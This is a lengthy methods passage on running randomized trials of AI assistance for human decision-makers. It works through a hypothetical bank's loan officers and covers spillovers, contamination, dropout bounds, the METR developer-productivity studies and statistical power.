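Besides random assignment (or something statistically equivalent), this prediction needs two conditions:

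```
Surrogacy:       W ⊥ Y | S, X
Comparability:   P ⊥ Y | S, X
```

W is whether an officer has the AI, Y is her December outcome, S is the set of early measures, and X is what the bank knew about her beforehand. P is whether she comes from the old records or the new experiment. Surrogacy means that once we know S and X, also knowing whether she has the AI doesn't help predict her December outcome. Comparability means that the early measures predict the December outcome in the same way in the old records as in the new experiment. Researchers can't test either condition with the early data alone.

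The method worked well for a job-training programme in California. Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the first six quarters of data there, using records from three other sites to link early and late outcomes. The prediction was close to the programme's measured effect over nine years.

AI assistance could easily violate both conditions. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks on an advert predict purchases when the advert is informative, but not when it is clickbait, which attracts clicks without making anyone want the product. An AI can likewise raise an officer's February accuracy without improving her judgment. The earlier relationship between time and accuracy may also no longer hold if officers with the AI save time by not reading the file.

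*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that in the Turkish school experiment, the unrestricted chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores in the later exam by 17%. Anyone predicting exam results from practice scores would have wrongly expected a gain. With the version that gave hints, practice scores rose by 127% and there was no detectable loss in the exam, so large early gains don't reliably signal harm either. In the logic-puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues also found that people's performance with AI overestimated how well they did without it afterwards.

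Officers also keep using the AI after February, whereas a training course usually ends long before its final effects appear. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) notes that continued exposure can affect people after the early measurements end. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) handles this by linking predictions from one period to the next. This works only if each period's measures capture every way that earlier use of the AI affects later periods. Measures of assisted work probably can't do this alone, because an officer can lose skill for months while the AI keeps her accuracy up, so the bank's early measures would have to include short tests without the AI.

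Experiments on online products are more encouraging. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the results after two weeks and after two months led to the same decision 95% of the time. The specialists they consulted agreed that effects rarely change sign. But the exceptions include changes that lower the quality of what people see. When Facebook removed some quality filters for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. An AI that raises people's accuracy but gives them less practice may be more like that case than like a typical website change.

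Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, even for finding out which early measures to trust. The bank could record several early measures in February, including accuracy without the AI, and check in December which of them predicted the final effects. If one did, later studies of similar tools might be shorter, although a single experiment can't show that the measure will predict the final effects in the next study.

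## Spillovers between decisions and between people

In a year-long study, the bank could randomly choose, for each application, whether the officer sees the AI's recommendation. Each officer would see recommendations on about half of her files, so none would have to work with or without the AI for months at a time. This decision-level randomization compares each officer with herself, so differences between strong and weak officers cancel out. It also gives the bank 60,000 random assignments a year instead of 60. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 52 randomized individual decisions.

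Because the same officer decides files with and without AI recommendations, seeing recommendations on half her files may change how she judges the other half. She may also respond to the recommendations differently than she would if every file had one. A spillover occurs when the AI used for one decision affects another decision. Spillovers also happen between people, as when an officer passes on a tip to a colleague who doesn't have the AI.

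### How one file affects the next

Raji and Liu model how often a judge follows an algorithm's recommendation when she would otherwise have decided differently. In their exposure model, she follows recommendations more often if more of her cases come with one, because people prefer a consistent routine. In the capacity model, she follows them less often as she receives more high-risk warnings, because she can act on only a limited number. In the trust model, she follows them less often the more mistakes she has seen the algorithm make.

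Here are invented versions for a loan officer. Half of the AI's recommendations are warnings, and a quarter are wrong.

| Model | How often she follows the AI against her own view | AI on half her files | AI on all her files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 20% + 0.4 × share of files with the AI | 40% | 60% |
| Capacity | 60% − 0.4 × share of files with a warning | 50% | 40% |
| Trust | 60% − 0.4 × share of files where she saw the AI err | 55% | 50% |

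A trial that randomly assigns the AI to half of each officer's files measures how officers behave with partial access, but a bank that buys the AI will have it on every file. The trial therefore understates the AI's influence on decisions if exposure matters most, and overstates it if capacity or trust matters most.

The usual analysis assumes that using the AI on one file doesn't affect the decision about another. The exposure, capacity and trust models all break this assumption in the same way. Suppose the officer's hundredth file comes with a recommendation she disagrees with. Under the exposure model, she follows it 20% of the time if none of her first 99 files had the AI, and 60% if all of them did. Raji and Liu's proof compares two such histories. The effect of the AI on the hundredth file therefore has no single value until someone specifies what happened on the other 99.

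In these models, the officer's decisions without the AI never change, but real officers might learn from the recommendations and apply the lesson to their other files. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a field experiment in which child-protection workers had an algorithmic tool for some referrals and not for others. Grimon and Mills argue that if workers had learned from the tool, children in the comparison group would have benefited too, and the study would have underestimated the tool's value. They saw little sign of such learning. The estimates stayed stable over the first three quarters of the trial, and workers reported no conscious change in how they investigated the other referrals.

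The stable estimates are reassuring but not decisive, since they would also appear if workers had learned everything useful in the first few weeks. The bias could also run the other way if workers had grown careless about the referrals they handled without the tool, because the comparison would then have made the tool look better than it was.

### What the Wisconsin data can show

The judge in the Dane County bail trial saw the risk score in about half of all cases, so the trial could suffer from all of these problems. The judge decided the 1,891 cases on 274 dates. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* tests for spillovers by checking whether decisions depended on the share of cases with a score on the previous date, and reports no significant evidence that they did.

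Raji and Liu object that this test can detect yesterday's scores influencing today's decisions, but can hardly detect the judge responding to the overall share of cases with a score, because that share soon settles near one half and then barely varies. They also looked at single days and found that the judge agreed with the score somewhat more often on days when more cases had one (a correlation of 0.26 among the cases with a score). They call this far from conclusive, and an average day had only about seven cases.

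To see how much judges' exposure to the score could matter, Raji and Liu divided the trial's cases among imaginary judges. In one version, two judges each had the score in half of their cases. In another, one judge had it in every case and the other in none. Changing the assignment altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men.

Raji and Liu programmed the simulated judges to respond to exposure, so the simulation can't show that real judges do. It also assumed that the simulated judges would, on their own, make the same decisions as the real judge, although the real judge had seen the score in half of those cases. A tenfold change may also be small in absolute terms, since the share of everyone in the trial released on a signature bond differed by only about 0.4 percentage points between the two groups of cases. Still, the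 simulation shows that the choice of who sees which cases can matter a great deal if the exposure model is right.

The accuracy of decisions typically changed only about a tenth as much as the decisions themselves. One likely reason is that the score's recommendations were right only about 54% of the time by Raji and Liu's measure, so a judge who followed them more often would gain only slightly more correct decisions than she lost.

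### How large the bias can be

Wang and Baiocchi calculate the bias in decision quality directly. For growing over-reliance, they use the model described earlier, where μ is the share of recommendations that are right, a is the AI's initial pull on decisions, and the carry-over coefficient b is how much long use adds to that pull. The share of decisions made with the AI is p.

```
AI on every decision, long run:     (2μ − 1) × (a + b)
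AI on a share p, long run:          (2μ − 1) × (a + b·p)

Bias of the trial:                 −(1 − p) × (2μ − 1) × b
```

Officers who see the AI on half their files build up only half as much over-reliance as officers who see it on every file. If the AI is right 80% of the time and b is 0.2, the bias is −0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.06, so the trial's long-run estimate is 6 points too low. If a is also 0.2, the trial's estimate is an 18-point gain when the true gain is 24 points.

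The other two models give different errors with the same numbers:

| How officers change | Bias formula | True effect | Trial finds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing over-reliance | −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)b | 24 | 18 | −6 |
| Alert fatigue | +(1 − p)(2μ − 1)(1 − μ)b | 9.6 | 10.8 | +1.2 |
| Learning when to trust the AI | −(1 − p)b | 32 | 22 | −10 |

Alert fatigue makes the trial's estimate too optimistic, because officers who see fewer recommendations tire of them less. The error is small here because the officers lose trust only when the AI is wrong, which happens on a fifth of files. The error is largest when officers learn which recommendations to trust, and in that case it doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy. A bank that doesn't know which pattern its officers follow can't correct its estimate, because it doesn't know the direction of the error.

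Running the trial for longer makes the bias worse, because officers have more time to adapt. Showing the AI on more files reduces the bias. With the AI on 90% of files, the bias when officers over-rely on it falls from 6 points to 1.2. But this leaves few unassisted decisions for comparison, which makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large.

### When a biased trial is still the better one

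Wang and Baiocchi's double wedge avoids this bias under their assumptions, but its estimates are noisier. Their simulations measure the typical total error, which combines bias and noise, and give the number of decision-makers above which the double wedge is more accurate:

| Carry-over coefficient | Over-reliance | Alert fatigue | Learning when to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (weak) | 3,678 | not reached | 1,247 |
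| 0.1 | 833 | not reached | 260 |
| 0.2 (strong) | 175 | 5,827 | better at every size tried |

The median trial that randomized decisions had about 28 decision-makers, far below most of these thresholds. Randomizing each decision separately is therefore often reasonable for a small, short trial that needs only a rough estimate of the global effect, even though that estimate is biased.

This advice has limits because a confidence interval reflects noise but not bias. In the over-reliance example, the bank's interval from 60,000 decisions could run from roughly 17 to 19 points when the true long-run effect is 24. Combining ten such trials would narrow the interval without moving it closer to 24.

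The thresholds also depend on how many decisions each person makes. In another set of simulations of over-reliance, the double wedge became more accurate at about 19 decisions per person when the coefficient was 0.1, and at about four when it was 0.2. A loan officer makes 19 decisions in a week. The bank could more simply give 30 officers the AI all year and the other 30 none. That comparison has a standard error of about 1.5 points, the same size as the bias from weak carry-over and much smaller than the 6-point bias from strong carry-over. For a year-long study, randomizing officers is safer.

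### Colleagues

Randomizing officers deals with spillovers between one person's decisions, but officers in the same branch also affect each other. Suppose the true global effect is 4 points, with officers at 70% without the AI and 74% with it. If officers without the AI learn from colleagues who have it and reach 71.5%, the measured effect is 2.5 points. If they instead get the difficult files that AI users avoid, and drop to 69%, the measured effect is 5 points.

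*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) gives evidence that AI use affects how people later talk to others. In the experiment, 97 people answered customer complaints with a chatbot set to sound either warm or formal. Each person then discussed the task with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used. Their remarks contained an average of 3.00 words from their own chatbot session, compared with 2.79 from sessions with the other version. The difference is small but statistically significant (p = 0.02). The experiment didn't test whether the listener learned anything or decided differently, so it supports only the first step of a spillover between colleagues.

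Shared resources can make a trial's results misleading even when participants don't talk to each other. Suppose the bank has a desk that verifies applicants' incomes and can handle 360 files a week. Officers without the AI send it four files each, and officers with the AI send eight.

| Officers with the AI | Files sent per week | Files the desk can't check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 0 |
| 30 | 360 | 0 |
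| 60 | 480 | 120 |

In a trial where 30 of the 60 officers have the AI, the desk answers every request and nobody loses out. When all 60 have it, the desk turns away a quarter of their requests, and the benefit shrinks. Wang and Baiocchi describe a medical equivalent, an algorithm that recommends more transfers to an intensive care unit with a fixed number of beds. Grimon and Mills found no evidence that their tool diverted resources from children in the comparison group. That supports their result for the trial, but a tool that uses up scarce resources may cause shortages only when everyone has it.

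### Randomizing whole branches

The bank could instead give the AI to all five officers in six branches and to nobody in the other six. Tips and work would then pass mostly between officers with the same assignment. The comparison estimates the total effect of equipping a branch, including what its officers learn from each other. The bank probably wants to know this total effect before buying the AI. This design doesn't solve the problem of the verification desk if all 12 branches share the desk.

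Easter, Thompson and colleagues (2021) argue in *Cluster randomized trials of individual-level interventions were at high risk of bias* that fear of contamination, meaning that the comparison group receives the treatment, is unlikely to justify randomizing whole sites in medical trials, although an interest in indirect effects might. They worry mainly that staff who know their site's assignment may recruit different kinds of patients. The bank can avoid the equivalent problem by enrolling all its officers before it randomizes the branches, and by preventing brokers from steering applicants towards the branches with the AI.

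Randomizing branches also makes the estimate less precise, so it is worthwhile only when contamination is fairly common. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers 234 articles on mental health trials, found that typically about one in eight people in the comparison group received the treatment. At that rate, a true effect of 4 points shrinks to 3.5, and a trial needs about 31% more people to have the same chance of detecting it. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* points out that adding people doesn't remove the bias; a larger trial would only estimate the 3.5 more precisely.

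One compromise is to randomize each site anew each day. The protocol for the *Enhanced PeriOperative Care and Health protection programme*, a hospital trial on preventing infections after abdominal surgery, does this so that a team gives every patient the same care for the whole day. Similarly, a bank could switch the AI on for a whole branch on random days. This would prevent officers from sharing recommendations on the same day, but over a year every officer would still have the AI about half the time, so the design can't show the effect of always or never having it.

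### Varying the share of people with the AI

A two-stage design measures spillovers instead of only preventing them. The bank first randomly assigns each branch a share of officers who will get the AI, then randomly picks the officers within the branch. These invented results come from four branches at each share:

| Officers with the AI | Accuracy with the AI | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
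| 0 of 5 | – | 70% |
| 2 of 5 | 73.5% | 71.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 74% | – |

Officers without the AI gain 1.5 points when two of their colleagues have it. Within the mixed branches, AI users are only 2 points ahead of non-users, although equipping a whole branch adds 4 points. A trial that mixed users and non-users in every branch would therefore have missed half of the benefit.

Twelve branches are too few to estimate the spillover precisely. Only 12 officers work without the AI in the mixed branches, so the 1.5-point spillover has a standard error of about 2.2 points, even if we ignore the similarity between colleagues. The design suits a large bank, or several banks that pool their branches.

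Relying on chance to produce branches with different shares of AI users works badly. If the bank tossed a coin for each officer, all five officers would use AI in only about one branch in 32, so the bank would probably have no such branch. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) had this problem with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software. The study found no significant differences between workers who had many close colleagues with a licence and workers who had few. But even in the group with many, only 37% of close colleagues had a licence on average, so the study couldn't rule out effects that appear when a whole team uses the tool.

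Raji and Liu suggest applying the same idea to individual decision-makers. Some officers would see the AI on none of their files, some on half and some on all. If officers who see it on all their files follow it more often than those who see it on half, then the amount of exposure affects how much officers rely on it. The Wisconsin trial couldn't test this because it had only one judge, who saw the AI on a single share of cases.

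### Comparison groups that use AI anyway

An officer without the bank's AI can still open a chatbot on her phone. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an experiment by Microsoft across many firms, most workers, with or without Copilot, could use other AI tools such as ChatGPT. The comparison therefore estimates what Copilot adds to the tools people already have. This estimate is useful to a firm deciding whether to buy Copilot, but it doesn't measure the effect of AI on people who would otherwise have none.

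Suppose the bank's AI raises accuracy from 70% to 74%, and a chatbot raises it to 73%. If 40% of the comparison officers use a chatbot, their group averages 71.2%, and the measured gain is 2.8 points instead of 4. In a long study, this share will probably grow. If it rises from 10% in January to 40% in December, the measured gain falls from 3.7 points to 2.8 even though the bank's AI is as useful as ever, and the bank could mistake the fall for habituation.

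Contamination can also hide lost skill. If a year with the AI lowers officers' unassisted accuracy by 4 points, and the chatbot users in the comparison group lose just as much, the withdrawal test shows a loss of only 2.4 points. Contamination could instead exaggerate the benefit of the bank's AI if a poor chatbot lowers the comparison group's accuracy.

A common correction is to divide the estimate by the difference in AI use, but this assumes both groups use equally good tools. Here it gives 2.8 / 0.6, or about 4.7 points, which is too high because the chatbot is slightly worse than the bank's AI.

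The bank therefore needs to measure contamination. Each month, it could ask officers in confidence how many of their last 20 files they used any AI for. It should ask both groups, because the AI users may also consult a chatbot. The bank can check their answers against logs from work computers, though these miss AI use on personal phones. It could also run a popular chatbot on a sample of anonymized files and see whether the comparison officers' decisions move towards the chatbot's answers during the year.

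To limit contamination, the bank could block chatbots on its computers and forbid officers to put applicants' data into them, which it may want to do for privacy anyway. It could also promise officers in the comparison group access after the study, so they have less reason to look for a substitute. Shen and Tamkin's trial runs showed that rules alone may not be enough.

How strictly to limit the comparison group's use of AI depends on the question. A bank that wants to know whether its AI is worth buying should let officers in the comparison group use whatever tools they normally would, and record which ones they use. A study of how AI affects human judgment needs a comparison group that actually works without AI, even if such a group has become unusual. In both cases, the bank should analyze officers who break the rules as part of the group they were originally assigned to, as in any intention-to-treat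 analysis.

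## Selection of participants and tasks, and dropout

Some people refuse to join a study because they might have to work without AI. Others withhold the tasks they most want to use it for, or leave partway through. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran nearly the same experiment on software developers twice within a year. By the second round, so many developers disliked working without AI that METR (2026) considers the result unreliable.

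### Developers who were slower with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first experiment, which used the AI tools of February to June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in large public software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in.

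Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

The simple averages differed by even more, at 34%, but the coin flips had happened to put slightly longer tasks in the AI group. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the developers' own forecasts:

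```
log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error
```

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the forecast of how long the task would take without AI. β measures the difference in time between tasks with and without AI that had the same forecast, and a value of about 0.17 corresponds to 19% more time with AI. Developers made the forecasts before the coin flip, so the AI couldn't have influenced the forecasts.

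The developers also promised to finish every task after the coin flip, so that they couldn't drop the hard ones from one group. They still left 7 tasks without AI and 6 tasks with AI unfinished, but the developers who finished everything had a similar slowdown of 21%. They deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because these proved too hard. Becker and colleagues reviewed these cases and found no sign that the developers dropped them because AI was allowed or forbidden.

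The researchers had less control over who took part. Developers who relied heavily on AI may have stayed away because they would have to work without it on half their tasks. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one participant said afterward that it would probably keep them from joining another study.

### The second experiment

In August 2025, METR began another study with newer AI tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150. It estimates that AI changed the time per task by −18% for the returning developers (95% interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%).

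Both intervals include zero, but a larger sample of the same kind wouldn't have solved the main problem, which was selection in who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers now refused to do half their work without AI, even when they could choose the tasks and be paid for them. One said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much the old way. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

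Withholding even one such task can greatly change an experiment's result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take 2 hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the experiment will show no effect. That result is correct for the other nine tasks, because a coin flip still decides which of them are done with AI, but it is badly wrong for the developer's work as a whole.

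Unfinished tasks cause a different kind of error, because developers abandon them after the coin flip. Some of METR's developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Suppose AI has no effect on how long tasks take, and each group contains five 1-hour tasks and five 5-hour tasks, for an average of 3 hours. If developers abandon three of the 5-hour tasks in the group without AI, the remaining seven tasks average 2.1 hours, and AI appears to make work 40% slower. Adjusting for forecasts would remove much of this error, but not the part due to tasks that proved harder than expected.

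METR also found that time had become hard to record. A developer who sets an AI agent to work may switch to an unrelated task while waiting, or have several agents running at once, and it is unclear which task should be charged for that hour. These problems don't all have to push the estimate in the same direction:

| Problem | Likely error in the estimated time saving |
|---|---|
| Developers who value AI most refuse to join | Too small |
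| Developers withhold tasks where they expect AI to help most | Too small |
| Lower pay makes people less willing to work without AI | Too small, because refusals and withholding increase |
| Developers abandon long tasks when they can't use AI | Too small |
| Developers record waiting time they spent on other work | Too small |
| Developers leave out time spent directing or checking agents | Too large |
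| Work done with AI has more tests and documentation | Too small for the value produced |
| Work done with AI is of lower quality | Too large for the value produced |

METR thinks its estimates probably understate the true saving. This is plausible, but it assumes that developers know which tasks AI helps with. In the first experiment, they misjudged its average effect by 43 percentage points. They might still be able to tell which tasks AI helps with most, even if they overrate it on all of them. But if they mainly withheld tasks they found tedious, the missing tasks might not have changed the result much.

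### Faster with AI, or slower without it

The 16 developers in the first experiment were 19% slower with AI on average, while the ten who returned for the second were 18% faster. Better tools could explain the change, and METR believes that AI sped developers up more by early 2026. But other differences could also have contributed, since the ten who returned may not be typical of the original 16, and they worked on different tasks for a third of the pay.

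Becker and colleagues also mention that developers may get worse at working without AI as they use it more. Suppose a task took a developer 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it in early 2025. If the same task later took 145 minutes without AI and still 119 with it, the experiment would show an 18% time saving even though the developer was no faster than before. Experienced developers are unlikely to have lost that much skill in less than a year, so skill loss probably doesn't explain the whole change, but a smaller loss could explain part of it.

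An experiment that randomizes tasks among people who use AI for the rest of their work estimates the effect of taking the tool away. To estimate the global effect, METR would need developers who had never used AI, and experienced developers like that were already rare by 2025.

### METR's proposed redesigns

METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. These would probably bring back some of the people who refused, since a developer might give up AI for a week but not for months. However, a one-week experiment can't measure habituation or a gradual loss of skill. Higher pay can also help in a long study if both groups receive it.

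Another option is to give everyone fixed tasks, so that nobody can hold any back. METR originally let developers choose their own tasks because ready-made ones tend to be small and unlike real work. The bank doesn't have to make this trade-off, since applications arrive whether or not an officer wants to decide them without the AI. It only has to stop officers from passing the awkward ones to colleagues.

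METR could also randomize by developer, so that each one uses AI on every task or on none. This would reduce the selection of tasks but, as METR points out, more developers would refuse to take part and the estimate would be less precise. Someone who won't give up AI for half their tasks is unlikely to accept a 50% chance of giving it up entirely. But studies of long-run effects have no good substitute for this design, because only people who stay without AI can show what would have happened without it.

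METR also proposes studying records of how developers work, asking better survey questions and testing what AI agents can do alone. These methods are practical because nobody has to give up AI, but they can't replace a comparison of work with and without it. Records show what people do after they have chosen their tools, self-reports are a poor measure, and how well an agent performs alone doesn't show how well a person works with it.

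The bank has an advantage over METR if it starts the study before it introduces the tool. Officers who have never had the AI aren't giving anything up by waiting another year for it. The bank could present the study as a rollout in random order, in which everyone eventually gets access. It should also give all 60 officers the baseline test before asking who will take part, so that it can compare those who agree with those who refuse.

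### Why this matters for decision quality

METR measured speed, not decision quality. A developer can finish sooner by writing worse code, and an officer can clear her files faster by approving everyone. But people refuse to take part because of what they expect to lose, so the same selection can occur in studies that measure mistakes.

Suppose the bank asks for volunteers. Twenty officers who are keen on AI would gain 10 points of accuracy from a year with it, and the other 40 would gain 1 point, so the average gain across the bank would be 4 points. If the keen officers don't volunteer because they might be assigned to a year without the AI, the study will find a gain of only 1 point.

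The result for unassisted skill can be just as misleading. If the keen officers would lose 10 points of unassisted accuracy because they rely heavily on the AI, and the others would lose 1, the true skilling effect is −4 points. Without the keen officers, the estimate is −1. The study therefore underestimates both the benefit of the AI and the damage to skill, and a manager could wrongly conclude that the tool hardly matters. Refusals by officers who distrust the AI could bias the results in the opposite direction.

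### Putting limits on what dropout could hide

Attrition, the loss of people or data after a study has begun, can undo the balance that random assignment created. Suppose the bank gives a withdrawal test in December. All 30 comparison officers take it and average 72%. Of the 30 AI users, 24 take it and average 70%, while the other six have left the bank or refuse to be tested without the AI. The measured effect is −2 points. If the missing six stayed away because they knew they would do badly, the true loss is larger.

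The bank can calculate how much larger by making extreme assumptions about the missing scores. Suppose it knows from experience that officers always score between 50% and 90% on such tests.

```
All six would have scored 50%:   (24 × 70 + 6 × 50) / 30 = 66    effect: 66 − 72 = −6
All six would have scored 90%:   (24 × 70 + 6 × 90) / 30 = 74    effect: 74 − 72 = +2
```

The worst-case bounds on the effect for all 60 officers are −6 and +2 points, before allowing for chance. The 8-point width is the share of AI users who are missing (20%) times the range of possible scores (40 points). If comparison officers also drop out, the bank has to add their missing share to the 20%.

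A narrower range requires an assumption about why people leave. Suppose having had the AI can make some officers skip the test but never makes an officer who would have skipped it take it. The comparison group then contains about six officers who would have been missing if they had spent the year with the AI. The bank doesn't know which six, so it calculates the effect for the two extreme cases. If it removes the six best, who average 80%, the other 24 average 70% and the effect is 0. If it removes the six worst, who average 64%, the other 24 average 74% and the effect is −4 percentage points.

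These trimmed limits, often called Lee bounds, run from −4 to 0. They apply only to officers who would take the test in either group, so they leave out those whom the AI made unwilling to be tested, who may have lost the most skill. Chance also adds uncertainty, because even the simple difference in scores between the groups of 24 and 30 officers has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

Becker and colleagues used a similar check for 27 tasks whose code nobody had reviewed by the end of the first experiment, which left the time developers would have spent on corrections after a review unknown. They assumed an hour of corrections for every such task in one group and none in the other, and then the reverse. Both assumptions were extreme, since corrections normally averaged 9 to 15 minutes, but the estimated slowdown was still 14% in one case and 23% in the other. The check worked well because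 few tasks were affected and only their correction time was missing.

The bank would do better to recover missing scores than to argue about them. If it persuades three of the six officers to take the test, the worst-case range shrinks from 8 points to 4, whatever they score. It could pay former officers to come back for a morning, which would cost much less than recruiting more officers for the year.

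### When people have the AI but don't use it

The measured effect of an AI shrinks when people who are given it don't use it much, such as officers who never open the tool or pupils who seldom open a tutoring program.

Take-up was fairly high in the first METR experiment. Becker and colleagues found from screen recordings that developers used no AI in about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, and used it in about 6% of those where it was forbidden. Use therefore differed by about 78 percentage points between the two groups of tasks. Scaling up the 19% slowdown to match full use gives a slowdown of roughly 25%. Like the bank's estimate for officers who use the tool, this assumes that access alone has no effect. It also assumes that the recorded tasks are typical of the rest.

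Where people already have access and won't give it up, researchers can use randomized encouragement. Everyone may use the AI or ignore it, but chance decides who receives a reason to use it, such as training, reminders or a small payment. Here is an invented version for a bank where all the officers have access:

| Officers who | Share | Use it if encouraged | Use it if not | Effect of using it |
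|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the AI | 20% | Yes | Yes | +8 |
| Use it only if encouraged | 40% | Yes | No | +4 |
| Never use the AI | 40% | No | No | −3 |

Encouragement changes only the middle group's behaviour. It raises AI use from 20% to 60% and the encouraged officers' average accuracy by 40% of 4 points, or 1.6 points. Dividing 1.6 by 0.4 gives 4 points, which is the correct effect for the middle group, but the average effect for the whole bank is 2 points. The design also can't show that the keenest users gain twice as much as the middle group or that the refusers would be harmed, because encouragement doesn't change what either group does.

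The calculation requires that encouragement affects decisions only by getting people to use the AI. A training course that also teaches officers to read company accounts would violate this condition. The calculation also requires that nobody uses the AI less because the bank encouraged it, as a contrary officer might.

These conditions are harder to meet over a year. Suppose some officers start using the AI in January because they were encouraged to, then stop in April. If the bank counts only the officers still using it in December, it will attribute any lasting effect on those who stopped to those who continued. The bank should record use every month and keep up the encouragement, so that most of the officers it persuades have similar histories of use.

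The estimate would also be imprecise. With 60 officers, the difference between the encouraged group and the rest has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and dividing by 0.4 raises this to almost 4. The bank would need about six times as many officers to match the precision of a trial in which everyone followed the assignment, so encouragement suits a large employer better than this bank.

Encouraging developers to use AI also wouldn't show its effect on those missing from METR's second experiment, because they already use it as much as they can. METR could instead encourage a random half of developers to work without AI by paying them for each AI-free week. Few would probably refuse to take part, since nobody would have to give up AI, but the result would apply only to developers who accept the money.

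### When people choose how much to use it

In a long study, people differ in whether and how much they use the AI. Heavy use isn't randomly assigned, so comparing heavy users with light ones isn't a randomized comparison. A four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, illustrates this problem. It measured loneliness, socializing with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it, rather than decision quality, but the problem arises with any outcome.

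*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, describes a study in which participants used a ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day. Participants were randomly assigned to use text chat, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. The nine resulting conditions showed no main effects on the outcomes. But people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier and socialized less at the end.

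The second finding is weaker evidence about what chatbots do to people, although it drew more attention. The correlation between time spent with the chatbot and change in socializing was −0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that change. People who socialized less at the start used the chatbot slightly more, but that correlation (−0.09) is too weak to explain much, and the link between time spent and socializing remained after Fang and colleagues adjusted for starting levels. However, an illness or a break-up during the month, which a questionnaire on the first day can't record, could both keep someone at home and give them more reason to talk to a chatbot.

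The companion paper also reports that, after adjusting for time spent, people with a voice chatbot were less lonely than those with a text chatbot. This adjustment weakens the protection of random assignment because the type of chatbot may have changed how long people used it. A text user and a voice user who both spent ten minutes a day may therefore be different kinds of people.

Dropout is also a concern, since only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study. With 61% of people missing, the worst-case bounds for a difference in socializing between two conditions would be about 6 points wide, on a scale from 0 to 5. The conditions ended up with an average of 109 people and no fewer than 99, so there is no obvious sign that many more people dropped out of one condition than another. Even with equal dropout, the kinds of people who left could differ between conditions, for instance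 if sociable people got bored with the engaging voice and lonely people with the neutral one.

After the four weeks, participants were on average less lonely and socialized less. The experiment doesn't show whether the chatbot caused either change, because every participant had one.

The bank would face the same difficulty if its heaviest AI users made the worst decisions in December. The AI might have weakened their judgment, or weak officers might have relied on it more from the start, just as students who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. To find out which, the bank could randomly vary how much officers use the AI, for example by making it available all year on a quarter of one group's files and on all of another's.

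## How many decision-makers a study needs

Refusals and dropout leave a study with fewer people to compare. The bank has only 60 officers to begin with, and their 60,000 decisions a year can't make up for the small number of people.

The power of a study is its chance of giving a statistically significant result if the true effect has a particular size. A result is usually called significant when its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, meaning the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were 1.96 standard errors, about half of all estimates would fall short, and the power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, is therefore about 2.8 standard errors.

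### Why 6,000 decisions count as 1,000

Suppose 30 officers have the AI and 30 don't, and officers without it get 70% of decisions right. A panel working without AI audits 100 decisions by each officer, or 6,000 in all. If these were 6,000 independent decisions, the minimum detectable effect would be 3.3 percentage points, and the trial could easily detect a true effect of 4 points.

Decisions by the same officer aren't independent, because some officers are better than others. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between officers. If average accuracy is 70%, an ICC of 0.05 means that officers' true accuracy has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so roughly two-thirds of them would get between 60% and 80% of decisions right in the long run.

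The design effect is the factor by which this correlation increases the number of decisions a study requires. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the formula, in which m is the number of decisions per person:

```
Design effect             = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC
                          = 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95

Standard error            = √(2 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 5.95 / 3,000) = 2.9 points

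Minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × 2.9 = 8.1 points
```

The 6,000 decisions carry as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. The trial can reliably detect an effect of 8.1 points, twice the 4 points the bank is looking for. Auditing more decisions hardly helps:

| Decisions audited per officer | Minimum detectable effect if decisions were independent | Actual minimum detectable effect |
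|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.4 points | 10.3 points |
| 100 | 3.3 points | 8.1 points |
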